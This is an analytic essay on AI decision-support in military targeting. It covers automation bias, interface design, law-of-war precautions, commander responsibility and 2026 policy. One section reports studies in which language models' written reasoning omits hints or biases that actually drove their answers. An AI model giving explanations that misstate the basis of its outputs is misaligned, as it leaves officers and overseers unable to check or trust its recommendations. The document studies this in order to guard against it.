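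In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets short films of a person approaching friendly troops, and the cadets decided whether to shoot with a simulated remote weapon. Some films carried labels like those of a vision model, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels, right or wrong, made no detectable difference to the cadets' decisions. The cadets could see whether the person held a rifle or a camera, so they had little need for the labels. The experiment did not test explanations, but it fits the idea that people resist bad advice when they can check it with their own eyes.

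### Why a language model's reasons may not be its reasons

Language models can write an explanation for almost anything, and their explanations are easier to read than shaded pixels. But a model produces an explanation fragment by fragment, like any other text, so a justification written after an answer is new text about the answer, not a record of the calculations that led to it. Many newer models write out their reasoning first, and this text can influence the answer, but so can other information in the prompt that does not appear in the reasoning.

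In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. In a separate test, one model's accuracy fell by 36 percentage points when the prompt suggested a wrong answer. The models' explanations discussed the content of the question and almost never mentioned the pattern or the suggestion.

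In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test on models that reason at length before answering, slipping hints about the answer into the questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned it 25 percent of the time on average, compared with 39 percent for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Their developers have since replaced both models, so these figures don't necessarily apply to the models now in Maven.

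A headquarters could run the same kind of test on its own model. Trainers could add a line saying that the brigade commander favours a strike and, if the recommendation changes, check whether the written reasons mention the commander. They could also change a fact that the model gives as its reason. If it recommends the northern road "because the bridge is intact", they could tell it that the bridge is down. If it still recommends the northern road but gives a different reason, the bridge probably wasn't the basis for the original recommendation.

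Hill and Blair compare a plausible but false explanation to telling a child that Santa Claus brought the presents. A targeting tool would be safer if the program that ranked the options printed the numbers it used. A language model could still put them into sentences, as long as the officer can see the numbers too.

### Designs that invite a challenge

Romeo and Conti recommend explanations that prompt people to verify the advice, because people who put more effort into checking are less complacent about an AI's mistakes. One way to prompt this is to have the officer record her own judgement before she sees the software's. Ziadeh and Knoche report studies in which this led to more appropriate use of AI and more accurate decisions. But most of Holbrook's participants, who had only their memory to check the advice against, deferred to it even after committing to an answer. The clinicians in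 Everett's study also scored slightly higher when the AI gave its opinion first.

Showing rival options gives her something to compare, and the table should always include "keep watching". A second AI's opinion is less clearly useful. According to research that Mishra and colleagues summarise, people rely less on the first AI when a second disagrees with it, whether or not the first was right. People also rely too much on panels of AI advisers that all agree. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate conclusions only when they conflict, and explaining what the conflict means for the system's reliability. The officer might read "Radio bearing points 800 metres east of the video. There may be two vehicles" instead of seeing three symbols in slightly different places.

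*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing users supporting reasons for a recommendation only when their trust is low. It cites earlier findings that people tend to believe plausible written explanations without examining them closely, so showing them all the time could encourage too much reliance. Showing them only to doubtful users may work well when the AI is usually right and the user is too suspicious. In a targeting tool, however, the software would present reasons for a strike whenever an officer hesitated, and her hesitation may be the last safeguard against a mistaken attack. Showing her the evidence against the strike as well would be safer.

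The case for flagging missing data comes more from accidents than from experiments. Before the Minab strike, some staff reportedly took the lack of a warning from Maven as a good sign. A display can avoid this by stating what the software has checked, such as "Building use last confirmed 2013. No later image compared." Officers then don't have to guess whether the lack of a warning means that the record is sound or that it was never checked. But they will soon stop reading these notices if every building carries one, so the software should make them most prominent where the missing fact could change the recommendation.

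Software should also make refusing a recommendation as easy as approving it. If Captain Ruiz could refuse with one tap instead of a written objection, and choose a reason such as "weapon unavailable", engineers would soon learn that the weapon-matching tool lacks data on which guns are in the repair shop. The headquarters would also have to keep a record of refused options, which the Israeli military reportedly failed to do with the Gospel. If commanders used that record to find out who was slowing the brigade down, officers would quickly stop refusing.

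The answer to a challenge also has to include new evidence. In 2015 an American gunship crew in Kunduz, Afghanistan, was about to attack what turned out to be a Doctors Without Borders hospital. One of the crew asked whether the people outside might be civilians. As Kovite recounts it, the reply from the ground was that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the nine people were hostile. The strike killed about 40 civilians. Kovite thinks a machine would be unlikely to use such circular reasoning, but a language model could easily answer "Why is it a launcher?" with a fluent description of launchers. A tool could instead show the latest image or request another sensor's view. If neither is possible in the time left, it should display that, so the officer knows her question is unanswered.

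## The commander's legal and moral responsibility

An officer who gets no answer before the launcher leaves must still decide whether to strike, and she can't transfer her legal duty to the software. The ICRC holds that people must make the legal judgements behind an attack, and that they and their superiors are responsible for those judgements. Some military lawyers disagree that people must make them. They read the law as requiring an analysis before an attack, and think software might one day do it as well as a person. Even if they are right, a court can't try a program, so the dispute affects how much of the work an officer may leave to a machine more than it affects who is responsible for a bad strike.

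### Duties before an attack

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the most detailed written rules on attacks. These rules apply whatever tools the staff used to plan the attack.

| Duty | Article | In the orchard example |
|---|---|---|
| Take constant care to spare civilians | 57 | Starts when the staff plan the search, not when the officer approves the strike |
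| Do everything feasible to verify the target | 57 | Use the drone overhead for another look if there is time |
| In doubt, treat a person as a civilian and presume that a house or school has no military use | 50, 52 | The people in the farmhouse are civilians unless evidence shows otherwise |
| Choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, as far as feasible | 57 | Prefer the small missile if it would do the job |
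| Don't attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage | 51, 57 | Weigh the family against the value of destroying this launcher |
| Cancel or suspend the attack if the facts turn out differently | 57 | Stop if a child walks into the video and makes the expected harm excessive |

The officer has to establish that the vehicle is a military target before she weighs the civilian harm. A launcher's high value can't make up for weak evidence that the vehicle is a launcher, although it can in the threshold formula.

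The treaty doesn't specify how much doubt is too much, as a percentage or otherwise, so a score of 0.81 can't settle the legal question even when it is well calibrated. When Britain ratified the treaty, the government declared that it understood the presumption of civilian status to apply only if substantial doubt remained after a commander had assessed the available information.

Several countries that use or face these systems are not parties to the protocol. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, Israel never signed, and India, Pakistan and Turkey are also not parties. They are still bound by customary law, which grows out of what states do in the belief that law requires it. The ICRC says the protocol's rules on fighting parallel customary rules that also apply in civil wars. *Principle of Precautions in Attack*, from the Swedish humanitarian organisation Diakonia,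 notes that the ICRC's study of customary law lists the duty of constant care as Rule 15. *Principle of precautions*, from CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, matches articles 57 and 58 to a longer list of customary rules.

Governments agree less about the details of customary law. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* used to deny that customary law contained a presumption of civilian status. Since July 2023 it has required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates they are military targets.

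### The reasonable commander

Courts judge a commander by what was reasonable at the time, not by how the attack turned out. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic laid waste to northern Norway because he believed Soviet troops were close behind him. They weren't, but an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of this charge because he had honestly judged the destruction necessary on the information he had. It convicted him of other crimes.

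The commander's judgment must also be reasonable, not just honest. In 2003 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. To decide whether an attack was disproportionate, the tribunal asked what a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) considers how this standard applies to AI advice. The courts have given little guidance on that, so any application to the brigade's officers is partly a guess.

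Suppose Major Okafor follows the recommendation of the fusion software, which engineers tested in the same valley that month. She compares the three sensor reports and finds nothing wrong, but the software has merged a launcher and a farm truck into one target, and the missile kills the farmer. She probably acted reasonably. The law allows for mistakes a careful person would also have made, and she was entitled to take the software's good test record into account.

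Another officer sees the notice "building data two years old" beside the farmhouse and approves the strike without moving the drone's camera to check the house, although the launcher's crew is still unpacking. Her position is much weaker because the notice was part of the information available to her and she had time to act on it. Even without that time, she could have allowed for more people in the house than the estimate showed. A court might be more lenient if the software put the same notice on every building, because nobody could then have told which notices mattered.

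Lieutenant Lind never learned that the estimates of civilian harm depend on an old database. His ignorance helps him only if it was reasonable. The fault is largely his if the limits were in a manual he had signed for, but it lies mostly with whoever assigned him to use the system if the brigade never told him. The wording in Galić also allows a court to consider what an officer in his post should have known, as well as what he knew. Trabucco and Larsen recommend that Danish commanders receive enough information about a system's training, testing and risks to meet the standard.

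Captain Ruiz has orders to forward the weapon-matching tool's top option. Trabucco and Larsen argue that a commander must stop using a system as soon as there is reasonable doubt about its reliability, even if higher authorities have mandated its use. That rule seems too broad. The tool's two mistakes about a gun in the repair shop are a good reason to check on guns but provide little evidence about its other outputs. Ruiz's duty should depend on what the tool gets wrong. If it had twice left out people living near a target, she should refuse to rely on its estimates, whatever her orders were.

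The time available also affects what counts as reasonable. Military lawyers distinguish deliberate targeting, which covers planned attacks on known targets, from dynamic targeting, which covers targets that appear too late to be included in that planning. The same duties apply to both, but many governments take "feasible" precautions to mean those that are practically possible in the circumstances. An officer planning to strike a depot next month therefore has to check more than an officer targeting a launcher that is about to leave.

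*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes inherent shortages of time, as when a nuclear missile may arrive in under 30 minutes, from induced ones, as when superiors press their staff to keep pace with the software. If feasibility depended only on the seconds an officer had, a headquarters could reduce its legal duties by setting higher quotas. It makes more sense to judge the officer by what was feasible in the time she was given, and her superiors by their reasons for giving her so little. Article 57 supports this reading because it applies to those who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it.

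### When following or refusing is reasonable

An officer can most easily defend following a recommendation when engineers have tested the system in similar conditions, she has used the available time to check the recommendation, and she has found nothing that contradicts it. The ICRC adds that relying on a single output to decide whether something is a lawful target is unlikely to satisfy the law. If there is no other evidence, the ICRC's position implies that she should normally hold fire. A crew that believes a missile is seconds from hitting them has a better case for relying on the system, because further checks may not be feasible.

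The rules on targeting restrict attacks and hardly ever require one. An officer who rejects a recommended strike may fail in her mission or disobey an order, but she doesn't violate her duties towards the people in the farmhouse, even if the software was right about the launcher.

A commander could breach the duty to take precautions by refusing advice that protects civilians. For example, a well-tested tool might warn that six people have entered a farmhouse, and she might ignore it because she dislikes computers. Or it might show that a small missile would destroy a launcher at less risk to civilians than a large bomb, and she might still choose the bomb. She could have a good reason, such as needing the drone's last missile to protect her own troops. Without such a reason, she has failed to take a feasible precaution that the tool had shown her.

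As decision support tools improve, more precautions become feasible, so the law may come to require more of the forces that own them. Trabucco and Larsen expect a growing demand for certainty. They quote the human rights lawyer Christof Heyns, who predicted that autonomous weapons would in practice have to meet much higher standards than people do, and they think this applies equally to decision support. They also warn that the demand for certainty could make commanders overcautious and lead legal advisers to repeat each other's work. A force could also escape the higher standard by not buying the tools, though their military value makes that unlikely.

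### The responsibility gap

If Okafor acted reasonably and a farmer is still dead, it may seem that nobody is responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described such a "responsibility gap" in 2004, arguing that the makers of machines that learn can't fully predict or control what the machines will do, so it would be unfair to blame them for it. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that the programmer couldn't foresee the particular attack, the commander didn't choose the target, and punishing a machine makes no sense. He concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because it must be possible to hold someone justly responsible for deaths in war.

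With decision support, an officer still chooses the target, and her signature identifies her as someone to blame. But the blame is fair only if she could have known better and acted differently. An officer with 86 seconds, one screen and pressure to approve may have been unable to do either.

The apparent gap in responsibility comes partly from treating criminal guilt, state responsibility and moral responsibility as one thing. War crimes generally require more than carelessness. In the Galić judgment, the tribunal held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of deliberately attacking civilians, but negligence could not. The statute of the International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge. An officer can therefore break the rules on precautions through carelessness without committing a war crime, and her state can still be responsible for the breach and owe compensation.

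Even before AI, a mistaken attack could lead to compensation and discipline without anyone going to prison. After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, a committee that reviewed the bombing campaign for the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor advised against assigning responsibility to the aircrew, who had been given the wrong target. It also thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information. The United States paid China $28 million for the damage and paid the victims $4.5 million, and the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six.

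Amoroso and colleagues think criminal responsibility can reach further. They argue that a force which uses a list of people knowing that about 10 percent of the names are wrong accepts the "virtual certainty" of attacking some people it is not allowed to attack. As it stands, the argument is too broad, because any army that strikes thousands of targets knows that some will be mistakes, with or without software. It is much stronger against a force that could have reduced the known error. If 20 minutes of checking would have removed most of the wrong names and the force had the time, it failed to take a feasible precaution each time it skipped the check.

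The usual reply to the responsibility gap is that duties extend to everyone who made the strike possible. Engineers must test the system in the conditions where soldiers will use it, buyers must find out what the tests left out, and commanders who authorise it must limit it to the tasks engineers have tested it on. Amoroso and colleagues want armed forces to define these roles explicitly, from design to operation. *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, a training case written with Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl, also divides responsibility. In its worst-case scenario, a commander follows a recommendation based on flawed data about civilian movements, and the strike causes heavy casualties. The case makes the developer responsible for the system's accuracy and the military responsible for training and guidelines, while commanders remain "ultimately accountable".

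Sharing a duty also carries a risk, because each person can assume that someone else will catch the mistake. At Minab, some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence, and Palantir replied that the underlying data were not its responsibility. Shared duties work only if each person has a specific task, such as confirming the date of a building record, and others can later check whether it was done.

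Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose naming one person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. That would stop people from blaming one another, but it could also produce a scapegoat. An officer who can't see the test results, slow the process or refuse a target would take the blame for people who can. The person named should be senior enough to do all three.

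Who gets blamed for a mistake can also affect later decisions. Amoroso and colleagues cite an argument that an operator who overrides the software takes personal blame if the decision turns out wrong, while one who follows it can blame the software. Even a cautious officer would then have a reason to approve the software's suggestion. A headquarters could reduce this pressure by investigating wrong approvals at least as thoroughly as wrong refusals.

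Even when everyone has met all these duties, some strikes will kill the wrong people. Such a strike is better described as an accident than as a gap, since nobody failed to do what they should have. Moral responsibility doesn't end there, though. The philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out that a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own will feel something a bystander doesn't, and that we would think less of him if he didn't. Okafor similarly has reasons to report the error, help the inquiry and find out whether other farms are at risk. She is less likely to act on them if she thinks of the strike as the machine's decision.

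### Meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have long asked for "meaningful human control", meaning that a person must have real control over an attack and not just press a button. The British group Article 36 introduced the term in 2013. According to Trabucco and Larsen, the group listed three elements. The people responsible need adequate information about the target, the area and the likely effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

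The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts, proposed a stricter version in 2014. It requires that the commander have full awareness of the situation and enough time to think about the target, and that there be a way to stop the attack quickly. Commanders in most wars have not had full awareness, so this version would rule out a good deal of ordinary artillery fire.

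Decision support always meets the requirement for a positive human action, but it may still fall short on information, time and accountability. Amoroso and colleagues therefore propose extending the idea of meaningful human control to it. People would have to be able to judge whether the software's picture of the situation is true, form a considered view of its recommendations, foresee the likely effects of acting on them, and filter out those they don't accept. To achieve this, they suggest that designers slow the process down where the stakes are high, commanders define who is responsible for what, and trainers teach "reflective skepticism" as well as which buttons to press.

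This version suits decision support better than the older ones because it is based on what the officer is able to do. Its main weakness is that it sets no minimum. Most cases will fall between an officer with a drone and ten minutes, who can judge whether the truck is a launcher, and one with a blurred picture and 30 seconds, who can't. Exercises with planted errors could measure how many an officer catches, but somebody would still have to choose a passing score and defend it.

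### Does the software need a weapons review?

Article 36 of the protocol requires its parties to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law in some or all circumstances. A missile clearly needs such a review, but it is disputed whether software that only recommends using the missile also needs one.

Klaudia Klonowska argues that much of it does. Trabucco and Larsen list her four criteria: whether a system could make it harder for a state to obey the laws of war, whether it is integral to military decisions, whether it provides intelligence that people can act on directly, and whether it is meant to affect the battlefield and can do so. The brigade's weapon-matching tool would probably meet all four, while a program that forecasts demand for fuel pumps would probably meet only one or two.

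Trabucco and Larsen reply that she overlooks the rigorous procedures for buying military systems, which already include extensive testing. They admit that much of this process is closed to the public and needs reform, and they suggest adding a legal review designed for software that isn't a weapon. Their reply is only partly convincing. A purchasing test can show that a classifier finds 90 percent of launchers, but legal reviewers would also ask whether an officer can cancel a strike when new facts arrive, or whether the tool treats a person of unknown status as a fighter. The cuts to the Pentagon's test office also make it risky to rely on the purchasing process alone.

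The United States isn't bound by article 36 but reviews weapons under its own policy. How closely lawyers examine a system can depend heavily on whether it counts as a weapon. Defense Secretary Hegseth's September memorandum on counter-drone systems sets a 10-day target for legal reviews of weapons and exempts non-weapons, such as passive sensors, from extensive review, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memorandum covers only defences against drones, but if the Pentagon treated targeting software the same way, a supplier would have good reason to describe its product as a sensor display.

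### Law and policy in late 2026

Besides the laws of war, several policies and pledges apply to these systems. A ministry's policy binds its staff, but the ministry can change it, and pledges are not legally binding.

| Text | Legal status | Covers decision support? |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, articles 50–57 | Treaty that binds its parties; many of the rules bind other states as custom | Yes, through the attack it leads to |
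| Additional Protocol I, article 36 | Treaty that binds its parties | Disputed |
| Section 1533 of the US defence act for 2026 | Statute that binds the Pentagon | Yes, by requiring assessments of AI models |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon policy | Only as part of a weapon system |
| Britain's JSP 936 | Defence ministry policy | Yes |
| Political Declaration of 2023 | Pledge | Yes |
| REAIM summit texts and UN General Assembly resolutions on military AI | Pledges and recommendations | Yes, in general terms |

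*DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023) sets policy for autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), from the Pentagon's news service, reports that the directive requires those who authorise or operate such weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that finds targets and points them out to an operator. It can therefore cover a recommendation program installed in a missile launcher but not the same program on a headquarters screen.

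In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. It also makes commanders accountable at every level, but in a passage about civil liberties and privacy, not targeting. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The deadline was 3 September, and it is uncertain whether the Pentagon met it.

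Outside experts have proposed different changes for the update. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would extend the directive to decision support. They want a legal review of each system, careful human review of every AI-generated target, and logs that include the model's written reasoning, although that reasoning may not show how the model reached its output. Just Security favours tighter definitions because people use "autonomous weapons" to mean different things. The Congressional Research Service (2026) also notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

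CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating any software that directs force as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This would cover a program that commands a swarm of drones but not the brigade's table of options, which an officer must still act on. The paper also suggests including any military software agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which would cover far more. CSIS wants the wider definition partly so that the United States can adopt autonomy faster, while Rosen and Anderson-Samways want one so that officials will examine decision support more closely.

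The Pentagon's joint targeting doctrine may matter more to a targeting officer. The department revised it in April without announcing the change, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. In the new version, the department envisages a move from people starting actions to AI starting them while people monitor. It acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but the document doesn't provide any. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The latest public version dates from 2018, so outsiders can't check that assurance against the current text.

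Congress could turn some of this into law. The House proposal from June calls for guidelines on AI that influences decisions on force, which would cover decision support. Section 917 of the Senate committee's defence bill for 2027 would authorise a new command for robotic and autonomous systems, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. That section would decide who buys and runs autonomous systems, but not how officers may use a system's advice. Neither measure is law yet, and the final bill could leave out both.

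Britain is a party to the protocol, so the treaty's duties bind its officers directly. JSP 936, the defence ministry's policy on dependable AI, applies to AI in general, whether or not a system counts as a weapon. The training case from Dstl shows how a project team might apply the policy. The team imagines the worst outcome before buying the system, then asks for a design that highlights uncertain data, offers alternative courses of action and encourages commanders to pause where they can. A British officer could cite the policy when asking for such features, but a family harmed by a strike could not sue on it alone.

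The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, covers military AI as a whole. Endorsing states agree that people who use or approve these systems should understand their limits well enough to make judgements in context and reduce the risk of automation bias, a standard Lieutenant Lind's brigade would not have met.

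The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced similar texts. The one from Seoul in 2024 affirms that people remain responsible for AI's use and effects and can't transfer that responsibility to machines. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration. The United States and China did not. The UN General Assembly affirmed in December 2024 that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle, but its resolution creates no new duties. The UN talks in Geneva that might lead to a treaty are about autonomous weapons.

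Amoroso and colleagues would prefer a binding treaty that covers decision support too. They recognise that relations between the major powers make such a treaty unlikely soon, and that some states are leaving existing agreements such as the ban on anti-personnel mines. Failing a treaty, they want each country to write the requirement into its military manuals, which could eventually help form customary law. A manual could also take effect much sooner, since a single government can order its officers to record what they checked before each strike.
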